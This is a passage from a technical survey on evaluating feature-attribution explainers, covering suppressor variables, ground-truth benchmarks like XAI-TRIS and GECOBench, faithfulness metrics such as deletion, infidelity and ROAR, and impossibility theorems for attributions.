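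Janzing and colleagues' distinction between a feature in the world and the number entered into the model also applies here. Entering a different x₂ changes the output, but a change in the disturbance itself changes both x₁ and x₂ and leaves the output the same. A user who reads measured reliance as a fact about patients is therefore mistaken, even if the explainer is perfect.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyze a more general case in which the noise in the two features is only partly correlated. If c is the correlation and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise in x₁ and x₂, the best linear model gives x₂ a weight of −c·s₁/s₂ times the weight on x₁. With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the two weights are almost equal in size. A feature with no association with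 the label can therefore look about as important as the only feature associated with it.

Haufe and colleagues list the gradient, LIME, integrated gradients, counterfactuals and both the interventional and conditional versions of SHAP among the methods that give credit to suppressors. Conditional SHAP does so even though it tracks information, because a suppressor can be informative in combination with another feature. On the input (1, 2), neither feature alone indicates whether z is 1 or −1, but the two together show that it is −1, so each has a conditional Shapley value of −0.5.

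The pattern approach, which scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, gives suppressors no credit. In the example, the covariance is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. But its scores can be wrong about reliance. If a model returns x₁ and ignores an exact copy of it, both features get the same score. The scores are also the same for every input, so they can't explain an individual prediction.

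The property is a reasonable requirement for a scientist, or for a doctor who reads the scores as medical signs. Haufe and colleagues' claim that debugging needs it too is less convincing. If x₂ came from a sensor that failed and started returning zero, the model's accuracy would fall from 100% to 67%, and an explanation that gave x₂ no credit would have provided no warning. An engineer needs to know that the model relies on x₂, and should then check separately whether x₂ is associated with the label, which requires only labelled data.

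### What tests of label relevance found

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) applied the idea to images in *XAI-TRIS*. Their networks had to distinguish a T from an L, each made of four blocks, in 64 × 64 pixel images. In the simplest task, each shape always appears in its own place. In another, the shapes can move and rotate. The background is independent noise, smoothed noise or part of a photograph. The correct explanation covers only the pixels of the shapes. When the positions are fixed, it covers both places, because a missing shape can also be a clue, as with Zhou and colleagues' watermarks.

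Smoothed noise creates suppressors because neighbouring pixels have similar noise, so a network can estimate the noise under a shape from the background beside it and subtract it. Clark and colleagues tested 16 explainers on three kinds of classifier and found that scores generally fell when they replaced independent noise with smoothed noise. With smoothed noise, an edge detector that never uses the classifier scored higher than nearly all the explainers on moving shapes and on a task that combines both shapes.

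They attribute the lower scores to suppressors, but they also changed how strongly the shapes stood out. In a task where the shape multiplies the background, the shape's strength was set to 0.64 with independent noise and 0.04 with smoothed noise. In the simplest task, the shapes were fainter in smoothed noise (0.02 against 0.03), yet accuracy rose from about 90% to 100%. We would expect this if the classifiers were using the background to cancel noise. If so, explainers that highlighted the background received lower scores for describing the classifiers correctly.

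The edge detector's success is a reason to doubt the test as well as the explainers. A sharp shape on a smooth background is easy to find without using the classifier, so a test that rewards finding it can't show that an explanation depends on the classifier.

*GECOBench* (Wilming, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) has the same problem with text. It uses 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia summaries of classic novels, each written in a female, a male and a non-binary version. A classifier has to identify the version, and the correct explanation consists of the words that differ. In one dataset all the gendered words change ("She touches the heart of her aunt" becomes "He touches the heart of his uncle"), while in the other only words about the subject do, so "aunt" stays. The score is the share of the attribution that falls on the changed words.

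On the second dataset, most explainers gave these words less than a quarter of the attribution. Integrated gradients did best across the versions of BERT, but no explainer matched a variant of the pattern approach that calculates how each word covaries with the label. This variant never uses BERT, so its high score reflects the data alone.

When Wilming and colleagues retrained different parts of BERT, explainers scored higher if the layer that turns words into numbers was retrained or fine-tuned. Scores were higher still for a small network trained only on these sentences. The researchers suggest that BERT's original training left it with gender stereotypes. If BERT partly relies on "kitchen" to classify "She prepares dinner in the kitchen" as female, an explainer that highlights "kitchen" would be right about BERT but would score lower. A higher score after retraining could therefore mean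 that the explanations improved, or that BERT stopped relying on stereotypes and the explainers correctly showed it. Deleting "kitchen" and running the classifier again would help distinguish these possibilities. The researchers acknowledge that label relevance is only one goal of explanation and that they don't expect any explainer to perform perfectly.

### The tasks behind L2X and INVASE

The original tests of L2X and INVASE also took their correct answers from generators. The L2X tasks use ten features, and the odds of each label depend on only some of them:

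- XOR: the odds depend on the product of two features.
- Orange skin: they depend on the sum of the squares of four features, so one label is more common far from the centre.
- Additive: they depend on a sum of separate functions of four features, most of them curved.
- Switch: one feature determines whether the orange-skin rule or the additive rule applies, and each rule has its own four features.

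INVASE's tasks use similar rules and combine them in similar ways. An explainer is supposed to pick out the features in the rule that applies.

XOR is a problem for the statistical association property because neither feature alone is associated with the label, although together they determine its odds. A positive x₁ is equally likely to come with a positive or a negative x₂. If the property is applied to one feature at a time, as Haufe and colleagues define it, any credit for either feature is an error. XAI-TRIS also has an XOR task, in which the label depends on whether the two shapes have the same sign, and no single pixel is associated with the label. Clark and colleagues avoid the problem by also accepting features that are related to the label by construction.

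Orange skin has the opposite problem, because its rule uses more features than a prediction may need. Suppose a model predicts the outer label whenever x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + x₄² is greater than 4. On the input (3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), x₁ alone guarantees the prediction, since its square is 9 and the other squares can't be negative. The correct minimal sufficient subset is {x₁}, but the generator's answer contains all four features, so {x₁} would have a recall of 1/4.

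Shapley values can score badly on the switch task. In a small version, a model returns a if c is 1 and b if c is 0, and all three features are fair coin flips. On an input where all three are 1, the generator labels c and a as relevant. The exact Shapley values are 0.375 for a, 0.125 for b and 0 for c. The unused feature b gets more credit than the switch c because b matters whenever c is unknown, while the positive and negative effects of c cancel out. Camburu and colleagues noted that Shapley values and minimal subsets tend to pick out the same features on these datasets, but this isn't guaranteed for a switch task.

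### When the network doesn't follow the generator

All these answers describe a trained network only if it learned the generator's rule. *XAI-TRIS* accepts a classifier with 80% accuracy, which could easily have learned something else. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier might use only some of the relevant pixels, so one of their scores measures only the share of the attribution that falls inside the shape. This score doesn't penalize an explainer for leaving out pixels that the classifier ignores. But an explainer that highlights the ignored half of the shape scores as well as one that highlights the half the classifier uses.

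High accuracy reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* uses images of circles, squares and triangles, each filled or empty, on backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Every class has the same mix of backgrounds, and the networks reach about 99% accuracy. The paper concludes that we can reasonably assume the networks used the shape's pixels, and that including the background in an explanation is "definitely an error".

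The first conclusion is plausible for the shape as a whole, but a network might recognise a triangle from its corners alone. The second doesn't follow. The shapes had random colours, so a network may have to find their edges by subtracting background pixels just outside the shape from pixels inside it, as in x₁ − x₂. The outside pixels would then be suppressors, which carry no information about the class but still affect the output.

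Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues (2027), in *BEAM*, call such answers "guessed" and instead construct the network themselves, as AttributionLab does. They found that explainers highlighted every instance of a concept even when only some contributed to the output. Testing against a mask from the generator might have missed this error, because the mask would normally mark every instance as correct.

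### Words that people highlight

Human rationales are an even less direct measure of what a network relies on, because annotators mark these passages as evidence for a label, usually without reference to a particular network. ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020, collects rationales for several text datasets. It scores explanations on how well they overlap with the rationales and, separately, on how the model's output changes when words are removed.

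In *GECOBench*, Wilming and colleagues object that the words people choose need not be statistically associated with the label, so cognitive biases can enter the test. Jacovi and Goldberg objected to scoring explanations against human annotations because the network may not use the words people choose.

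## Scoring the explanation, with and without known reliance

A tester who knows what a model relies on still needs a way to score an explanation against that knowledge. The same explanation can score very differently under different methods, so the method has to suit what the explainer is meant to recover.

### Scores that fit the target

The natural way to score an attribution is by its signed error, which is the explainer's value for each feature minus the exact value. In "Tastes good, refreshing", the exact Shapley values are 0.4 for "Tastes" and 0.1 each for "good" and "refreshing". If an explainer returns 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, its errors are −0.1, 0.1 and 0. The mean absolute error is 0.067, or 11% of the output of 0.6.

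The score for a returned subset should depend on whether it is one of the program's minimal sufficient subsets. The taste program has two for this review, {"Tastes", "good"} and {"Tastes", "refreshing"}, so an explainer that returns the second should be scored as correct.

| What counts as correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| {"Tastes", "good"} only | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Whichever correct subset matches best | 1 | 1 |
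| Every word in either subset | 1 | 2/3 |

The first row penalises the explainer for choosing the other correct answer, and the last penalises it for leaving out a word that a minimal subset has to leave out. The last row would also give the wrong answer {"good", "refreshing"} the same precision of 1 and recall of 2/3, although the program returns 0 without "Tastes". The best match is therefore the right comparison for an explainer that is meant to return one subset. If it is meant to return all the minimal subsets, the tester should count how many it found, here one of two.

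With many features, nobody can list every correct subset, but a tester can still check the one the explainer returned. The tester runs the model on that subset and on every smaller subset of it, using the same removal rule. This takes four runs for a two-word subset and 1,024 for a ten-word subset.

A score based on feature rank can compare attribution and subset explainers only on inputs where both targets allow the same order. The first film review is such an input. In the second, "nice" has a higher Shapley value than "very", but only "very" is in the minimal subset, so the score must penalise one of two correct explanations.

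The tester should also state a rule for ties. "Good" and "refreshing" have equal Shapley values, so software that picks the top two words has to choose between them, perhaps by their order in the text. The tester should average the score over both choices. If only {"Tastes", "good"} counted as correct, precision at 2 would be 1 with "good" and 0.5 with "refreshing", for an average of 0.75.

Many scores ignore signs, which can hide serious errors. In the overall beer review, "bad" has a Shapley value of −0.30. An explainer that returned 0.30 would get a perfect score if signs were ignored, but its signed error is 0.60. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) points out that the correct sign also depends on which output is being explained. Suppose a network chooses between two classes whose logits both start at 0, and a feature adds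 1 to the first logit and 3 to the second. The feature raises the first class's logit but lowers its probability from 50% to 12%.

### Chance and variation between networks

Zhou and colleagues found that SHAP put an average of 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image. Random scores would have put about 40% there, so we can measure how far SHAP got from chance to perfect:

(score − chance) / (perfect − chance) = (69 − 40) / (100 − 40) = 0.48

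An explanation that puts 40% of its attribution in a region scores 0.39 on this scale if the region covers 2% of the image, and 0 if it covers 40%. Correcting each image's score before averaging is better, because the regions differ in size.

A perfect explanation can put less than 100% of its attribution on the region being scored. In the earlier example of a network that responds to both a watermark and a bird, the exact Shapley values put only 57% on the watermark. If the region covers 40% of the image, an explainer that puts 50% there scores 0.17 when perfect is set at 100%, but about 0.6 when it is set at 57%.

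Photographers tend to put objects in the middle, so an explainer that always highlights the middle will beat random scores without using the network. The score expected by chance therefore isn't always the region's share of the area either. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) notes that benchmarks for image explanations have long corrected for this centre bias. One correction is to score each heat map against the region from a different image. *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024) suggests an edge detector as a tougher baseline than random scores.

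Results can also vary from one trained network to the next. In Zhou and colleagues' harder beer-review test, the informative articles got an average of 15.9% of the attention over 11 networks, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points. The standard error is therefore 7.7 points, and a rough 95% interval runs from −1% to 33%. That range includes 4.1%, the articles' share of the words, so even 11 networks don't show that attention did better than chance. Scoring more reviews with the same networks would hardly narrow the interval. To compare two explainers, a tester should run both on the same set of retrained networks and measure the difference within each network, since some networks may be harder to explain than others.

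### Tests for when reliance is unknown

Nobody knows exactly what the hospital's X-ray network relies on, so most researchers use substitute measures that don't require knowing this. In the table, N is the full set of features, R is a selected subset, aᵢ is the score of feature i, and I is a random change to the input. As before, v(S) is the output when only the features in S are known.

| Test | Formula | Good result |
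|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Average over k of v(N without the top k features) | Low |
| Insertion | Average over k of v(top k features) | High |
| Comprehensiveness | v(N) − v(N without R) | High |
| Sufficiency | v(N) − v(R) | Low |
| Sensitivity-N | Correlation between Σaᵢ over S and v(N) − v(N without S), for random sets S of one size | High |
| Infidelity | E[(ΣIᵢaᵢ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²] | Low |
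| ROAR | Accuracy of a network retrained on data without the top features | Low |
| Parameter randomisation | Size of the rank correlation between the scores before and after randomising the network's weights | Near 0 |

The ERASER benchmark introduced comprehensiveness, which measures whether the model needed the selected words, and sufficiency, which measures whether those words were enough. The two measures can rank two subsets differently even when the subsets are the same size. On "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", the film program returns 0.9.

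| Subset | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| {"very", "good"} | 0 | 0.2 |
| {"good", "nice"} | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The first subset, which is the minimal sufficient one, scores better on sufficiency, but the second scores better on comprehensiveness because the program returns 0 once "good" and "nice" are removed.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that any two of sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity can give opposite rankings. They argue that these tests share the idea that a faithful explanation makes an accurate claim about the model. But a list of words could mean that the model needed those words or that they were enough on their own, and each test checks only one of these readings.

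### Deletion and a redundant pair

Deletion removes features from the highest score down and records the output after each step. Insertion starts from a blank input and adds features in the same order. If the top-scored features matter, the output should fall quickly under deletion and rise quickly under insertion. Both tests can produce off-distribution inputs, but deletion has another problem that realistic inputs would not fix.

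The network described earlier adds 10 to a bird's logit if the beak or tail is present, adds 1 for the wings, and ignores the eyes and feet. Here are the scores for three explanations that each rank the five parts.

| Order, most important first | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| beak, tail, wings, eyes, feet | 2.4 | 10.6 |
| beak, wings, eyes, feet, tail | 8.2 | 10.8 |
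| eyes, wings, feet, beak, tail | 8.2 | 4.8 |

The second explanation ranks the beak first, which alone is enough for 10 of the 11 points. The third ranks the irrelevant eyes first and the beak fourth. Deletion gives them the same score, because the logit stays at 10 or more until both the beak and the tail are gone, and both explanations rank the tail last. Insertion scores the second explanation above the third, but also slightly above the first, even though the first correctly ranks both the beak and the tail above the wings.

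Stopping the deletion test early can make it worse. Gevaert and colleagues remove at most 15% of the pixels to keep the images from becoming too unusual. If the test on the bird stops after one part, an explanation that puts the wings first looks best, because removing the wings lowers the logit to 10, while removing the beak leaves it at 11. The deletion score can also depend on how the software orders ties. Occlusion gives the wings 1 and every other part 0, so its score over all five parts can range from 4 to 8.

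### Predicting the effect of random changes

Sensitivity-N and infidelity evaluate all the scores instead of just the top ones. Sensitivity-N removes many random sets of features of the same size and checks whether removing sets with a higher total score causes a larger drop in the output.

Because the sets are all the same size, adding 1 to every feature's score raises every total by the same amount and leaves the correlation unchanged. Sensitivity-N therefore can't detect an explainer that overstates every feature's score by the same amount. It can also be noisy. Gevaert and colleagues used 100 random sets per image, but a standard image has about 50,000 pixels. When they repeated the test on the same images, removing segments instead of single pixels gave much more stable results.

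Infidelity is the squared error when the scores are used to predict how much the output will fall after a random change to the input. It treats the scores as slopes, so a Shapley value or an occlusion score first has to be divided by the distance between the feature and its baseline. For max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1) with a baseline of 0, that distance is 1, so the scores stay the same. Removing one feature has no effect on the output, so occlusion's scores of (0, 0) give no error, while the Shapley values of (0.5, 0.5) give a squared error of 0.25. Removing both features lowers the output by 1, which the Shapley values predict exactly, while occlusion's squared error is 1. Which method has the lower infidelity therefore depends on the mix of changes chosen for the test.

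A common version of infidelity multiplies all the scores by the factor that minimizes the error, so that explainers with different scales can be compared. An explainer whose scores are all ten times too large therefore gets no penalty.

### Retraining after removal

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", removes the highest-scoring features from every image in the dataset, then trains a new network on the altered images so that they are not off-distribution for it. If the explainer found the features that matter, the new network should be less accurate than the original.

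The retrained network may not rely on the same features as the original. Suppose the original X-ray network identifies the hospital only from the metal token, and a perfect explainer marks the token. After the tester removes the token from every image, a retrained network can identify the hospital from almost any other region, so accuracy barely falls. The explainer's ROAR score would make the token look unimportant, even though the original network relied on it. An explainer that marked every region that identifies the hospital would score better on ROAR, but it would be wrong about the original network.

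Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their comparison because they think it measures how informative features are in the data rather than what a particular model uses. They add that the shape or position of the removed region can still be informative. If an explainer marks the timestamp on the cancer centre's images, removing it leaves blank corners that identify those images just as well.

The paper that introduced ROAR reported that many popular explainers did no better than random scores. Cai and colleagues think much of this comes from how ROAR handles negative scores. When ROAR removes the highest-scoring features first, features with large negative scores stay in the image. Such a feature may act as evidence for another class in the original network, but it can still help a retrained network recognise the correct class.

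They tested the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients on three datasets of small images. With 90% of the features removed, all three explainers did worse than random on ROAR. They then reversed the procedure, keeping the top 10% of features and removing the rest, so that higher accuracy was better. In this test, integrated gradients came first on all three datasets.

They also propose a faster version that retrains only the network's last layer. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training time, it is about 100 times faster. They ran it once removing the features with the lowest scores first and once removing those with the largest scores first, ignoring signs. The table shows the area between the two accuracy curves; a larger area is better.

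| Data and network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 26.01 | 39.48 | 72.48 |
| CIFAR10, WideResNet | −1.44 | 5.24 | 20.03 |
| STL10, EfficientNet | −0.41 | 0.92 | 21.67 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 2.84 | 9.58 | 21.50 |
| ImageNet, Swin transformer | −5.02 | 14.43 | 3.31 |

Freezing the earlier layers sensibly keeps the test close to the original network, because the network can reuse what it already detects but can't easily learn to detect something new. The evidence that the new tests are more accurate is weaker. Cai and colleagues had no network with known reliance, so they judged each test by whether it ranked integrated gradients first, as they expected from theory. But integrated gradients measures each feature against a baseline, and the tests replaced removed features with that same baseline. Integrated gradients may have ranked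 first only because it and the tests define removal in the same way.

Integrated gradients did badly on the Swin transformer, and Cai and colleagues blamed the explainer rather than the test. They suggest that effects may have cancelled along the straight path it integrates along, as they do for (x₁ − x₂)² at (1, 1), where both features get zero attribution. A smoothed version of integrated gradients scored 30.05 on the same network, which fits that suggestion but doesn't prove it.

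As with L2X and INVASE, keeping the top features also creates a risk that the pattern of kept pixels will reveal the class to the retrained network.

### Randomising the network

The parameter randomisation test replaces the network's weights with random numbers and runs the explainer again. An explanation of what a network learned should change a lot once the learned weights are gone. If it doesn't, the explainer is probably responding to the image, as an edge detector would.

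Gevaert and colleagues counted an explainer as failing if the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was above 0.2 in absolute value. Guided backpropagation failed on all eight of their datasets. XRAI, which scores regions of an image, passed on MNIST, the only dataset its inventors had used for this test, but failed on others. ScoreCAM, a class activation method, failed on many datasets, although its inventors had inspected the maps by eye and reported a pass.

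Passing the test is weak evidence, because an explainer that returned new random numbers each time would pass with a correlation near zero. For the same reason, the test can favour explainers with noisy scores. Failing is more informative, but it can depend on the task. If a network that adds up every pixel gets new positive weights, for example, it still relies on every pixel, so a correct explanation might hardly change.

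### How the substitutes compare with a known mask

Zhang and colleagues wrote their colour-counting network by hand, so they could check some of these tests against the correct answer. They ranked eight explainers by F1 against the mask for the winning colour, then ranked them again by insertion, deletion and Sensitivity-N. All three tests replaced pixels with black, which makes this network behave unpredictably. They then repeated the comparison on a version of the network that they describe in the main text as free of this problem.

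| Rank correlation with F1 | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable on black, as reported | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Unpredictable on black, recalculated from the ranks | −0.36 | −0.19 | 0.02 |
| Problem removed, as reported | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Problem removed, recalculated from the ranks | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.43 |

The reported rank correlations don't match the ranks printed in the same tables, so one of them must be wrong. Both support the conclusion that the substitutes agree poorly with the mask when the replacement colour is unfamiliar to the network. Even the highest reported correlation in the first row, 0.65, is not strong evidence of agreement, because with only eight explainers a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level.

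It is less clear how much of the disagreement the black pixels caused. The second comparison used a different mask, which covered all four colours instead of just the winning one. According to the paper's appendix, the second network is also still susceptible to unfamiliar colours, which contradicts the main text. Some of the disagreement may come from F1, because it also penalises uneven scores, while deletion depends only on the order of the pixels.

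Zhang and colleagues report correlations of 0.94 to 1.00 on their other task, where the network returns the remainder after dividing the number of white pixels by 30. They had to change the tests for this task because removing 30 white pixels leaves the output the same. The new tests change one pixel at a time and count a step as correct if the output changes. As they note, this count equals the number of white pixels changed, and the correct mask marks exactly the white pixels. The tests were therefore almost certain to agree with that mask.

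On this task, four of the eleven methods had the same insertion score to four decimal places, and two of those were the same method under different names. The researchers still gave all four separate ranks. The squared rank differences that kept the insertion correlation below 1 total 14, and these four methods account for 12 of that.

### Disagreement among the tests

Gevaert and colleagues compared these substitutes on a larger scale, using 14 explainers and 256 correctly classified images from each of eight datasets. Most pairs of tests had a low correlation. Explainers that produce coarse maps did well on different tests from those that produce fine-grained maps, especially with larger images.

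Results also changed from one dataset to another. DeepSHAP takes much more computation than the similar method DeepLIFT. It scored better than DeepLIFT on 60% to 80% of ImageNet images in most tests, but DeepLIFT scored better on most MNIST images in almost all tests. A developer therefore can't safely choose an explainer based on its results on a different dataset.

Even within a single test, results depend on what replaces the pixels. On ImageNet, Gevaert and colleagues compared versions that used a constant, a blurred copy or random values. Correlations between versions of the same test ranged from 0.54, for insertion with constant and random replacements, to 0.92. Gevaert and colleagues describe the versions as generally redundant, which is reasonable at 0.92 but not at 0.54. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) adds that results depend on the size of the regions removed and on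 whether the test tracks the predicted class or the correct one.

Shanklin and colleagues' argument explains part of this disagreement, since tests of different claims should give different rankings. Noise probably explains some of the rest. Most of the tests ranked the explainers inconsistently from image to image, and Sensitivity-N was unstable on large images.

### When the test and the explainer share a definition

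Many explainers compute or optimise nearly the same quantity that a substitute measures.

| Test | Explainer with a similar or identical target |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency, insertion | SIS and other searches for a small subset that preserves the output |
| Comprehensiveness, deletion | Searches for a small subset whose removal changes the output |
| Sensitivity-N, removing one feature at a time | Occlusion |
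| Infidelity with tiny changes | Gradient |
| Infidelity, removing one feature at a time | Occlusion |
| Infidelity with KernelSHAP's mask weights and an exact total | Shapley values |

The overlap is closest when the explainer and the test use the same removal rule. For example, occlusion with a grey baseline gets a perfect correlation on Sensitivity-N if the test also removes one feature at a time and replaces it with grey. This confirms the software works, but any other explainer would score lower because it has a different target.

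SEAMS, a newer explainer, searches for a soft mask that preserves the network's output. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), which introduced SEAMS, reports far better insertion scores for it than for integrated gradients. We should expect SEAMS to do well on this metric, because it is designed to preserve the output and insertion measures how well an explanation's top pixels restore it. The result is useful to someone who wants a sufficient region, but it doesn't show that integrated gradients misdescribed the network.

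US law requires lenders to state the principal reasons when they reject a credit application. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed computing Shapley values for groups of related features, with an approved reference profile as the baseline, and reporting the groups with the highest values. Shanklin and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of reasons, this method selects exactly the notice that scores highest on a particular correlation test. The test replaces random groups of features with the reference values, using KernelSHAP's weights, and checks whether the applicant's risk score falls more when the replaced features include a larger share of the stated reasons. If the bank used this test to check its own notices, they would always get the highest score, whether or not they told applicants what they needed to know.

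## Judging what a passed or failed test shows

A failed test counts against an explainer only if a correct explanation would have passed. Suppose a timestamp has such a large effect that exact Shapley values must rank it first. If SHAP ranks it fifth, it has estimated those values badly, and its settings are unreliable for finding such marks. Occlusion gives zero to one of two interchangeable watermarks because the prediction stays the same without it. That zero correctly shows that the prediction didn't need that watermark, so it is a failure only if the user wants to know something else.

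A pass supports only a narrow conclusion. If an explainer finds the watermark in all of 100 networks, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. That limit applies only to networks of the same design that learned to rely on the same kind of mark. In Bastings and colleagues' tests, for example, the length of the gradient reliably found two-word shortcuts in BERT but not in an LSTM.

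### Why a score can't settle what happens nearby

For one common use of attributions, no number of passes could justify a general guarantee. People often look at a feature's score and infer what the model would do if that feature changed a little. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that with SHAP or integrated gradients, no rule for making this inference beats guessing on every model. Their theorem has three conditions:

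- The attribution method is complete (its scores sum to the change in output from the baseline) and linear. Linear here means that if the model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.
- The baseline includes values of the feature outside the range of changes that the user cares about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave in any given way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

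Suppose a user wants to know whether the output responds to a small change in a feature. A rule's sensitivity is its probability of detecting a response, and its specificity is its probability of correctly reporting none, each measured on the model where the rule does worst. Under the three conditions, the two sum to at most 1, which flipping a coin or always answering "yes" also achieves.

Three models with a single feature show why. The input is 2 and the baseline is 0.

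| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Score | Effect of raising x slightly above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(x, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | none |
| x/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | output rises |
| 2x up to x = 1, then 3 − x | 0 | 1 | 1 | output falls |

Completeness makes the score equal the difference between the outputs at 2 and 0, which is 1 for all three models. The user wants to know what happens around 2, and the score contains no information about that. The general proof works the same way. Whatever a model does near the input, we can give the feature any score we like by changing the model further away. Models can also behave identically near the input and get different scores. For example, a model that always returns 1 returns the same outputs as min(x, 1) around 2, but its score is 0.

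The theorem therefore implies that a positive score doesn't guarantee that raising the feature would raise the output, and that a zero doesn't guarantee that the output ignores the feature, though both readings are popular. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival results.

However, the theorem doesn't show that the scores are wrong. In the example, the score of 1 is the difference between the output and its baseline value, which may be what the user wanted to know. The theorem describes the worst case over a whole class of models, so it also doesn't show that SHAP is no better than guessing on a particular network. If we knew the model was linear, we could work out its behaviour from the scores. The plain gradient is not complete, and its values at 2 (0, 0.5 and −1) correctly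 distinguish the three models for small enough changes. Occlusion isn't complete in general either, but it gives all three models a score of 1, so a method the theorem doesn't cover isn't necessarily safer.

This impossibility theorem limits what users can infer from methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity, as Shapley values do. Sarpong and Commey describe it as ruling out any method with all of a short list of desirable properties, which is a different claim.

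Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three sets of small images. They used each attribution method to predict whether raising or lowering a feature by up to 10% of its range would give a higher output, and whether changing it would move the output unusually far. Predictions based on SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on the images.

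Part of this result comes from how the researchers read the scores. When asking whether to raise or lower a feature, they treated a high score as a reason to raise it. But if a model returns x, the input is −1 and the baseline is 0, the score is −1 even though raising x raises the output. Dividing the score by the input minus the baseline would give the right slope. This sign error may explain why integrated gradients generally did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum, since no value in the data is below that. The objection doesn't apply to the theorem, which covers every way of reading the score.

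### Rankings that change after retraining

More recently, *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) argues that when features are correlated, no ranking can be at once faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of features, not that scores sum to the output. This claim needs more caution because the May 2026 manuscript, by three independent researchers, names no journal or conference on its title page and appears to be a preprint without peer review.

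Suppose two features are nearly copies of each other. A network trained with one random seed may rely more on x₁, and one trained with another seed may rely more on x₂. Any ranking of the two features that stays the same for both networks must then be wrong about one of them. This argument holds whenever such pairs of networks exist. The team also checked 305 theorems in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. This check shows that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe how real models train.

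Caraker and colleagues report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties between interchangeable features. As with removing features by retraining, the averaged scores describe the training procedure more than the model in use. They also conclude that SHAP can't reliably audit models for proxy discrimination, since the answer may depend on the random seed. That doesn't follow for an audit of one deployed model, because a correct audit should change if retraining changes which feature the model relies on. A tester who sees a ranking flip should therefore check each ranking against the network it explains before calling the flip a failure.

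### Running the model on the change in question

Bilodeau and colleagues propose changing a feature and running the model instead of using attributions. If the output never responds to the feature, no trial can show a response, so this method never finds one that doesn't exist. It can miss a response that occurs only in a narrow range of values, but more trials make this less likely.

They calculate how many trials a user needs when the output can't change faster than the features do. If the aim is to detect a 1% change in the output when the features change by up to 5%, then by their formula five random trials detect a response to a single feature with a probability of 92%. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, a probability above 90% takes roughly 20,000 trials, because the response may appear only for certain combinations of values. In practice, users usually don't know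 how fast a network's output can change, so the exact guarantee is hard to obtain.

Many questions need far fewer trials. To find out whether the X-ray network responds to the timestamp, the hospital can add it to a few hundred images, remove it from others and compare the predictions. Testers establish known reliance the same way, and the hospital doesn't need an explainer to answer that question. But the hospital can run this test only if someone already suspects the timestamp.

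### Shortcuts nobody suspects

In a planted-feature test, the tester knows which feature to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* whether explanations help people who don't have that knowledge. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added one of three shortcuts to the images of a single class: a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background.

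To test whether a network relied on a shortcut, the researchers added the shortcut to clean images that the network had assigned to other classes and measured how often the prediction switched to the shortcut's class. They classified a network as relying on the shortcut if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every shortcut and class.

They then scored how similar the heat maps were, out of 1, to a mask that gave all the credit to the tag. On tagged dog photographs, gradient maps scored 0.71 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.76 for normal networks, which ignored it. Someone who tested only the networks that relied on the tag might have taken 0.71 for a pass and missed how little the score depended on that reliance. On the hand X-rays, the networks that relied on the tag scored higher, at 0.65 against 0.56. None of the methods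 reliably revealed the blurred background.

On clean images, Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from the two kinds of network and concluded that the maps gave no clear warning. The similarity scores are hard to interpret. For the tag on hand X-rays, gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients scored 0.35 to 0.39, which the researchers class as weak similarity, so the maps did differ. But maps from two normal networks might differ just as much, and the main results don't include that comparison. Also, a correct explanation may not reveal that a network uses the tag when the image doesn't contain one, because many removal rules can't add a tag.

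The study with people is more informative. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned only some participants about possible shortcuts. They tested SmoothGrad maps, a method that lists influential training images, and TCAV, which measures how strongly a network responds to a concept the user names in advance. The table shows the median ratings.

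| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Shortcut, no warning | Shortcut, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
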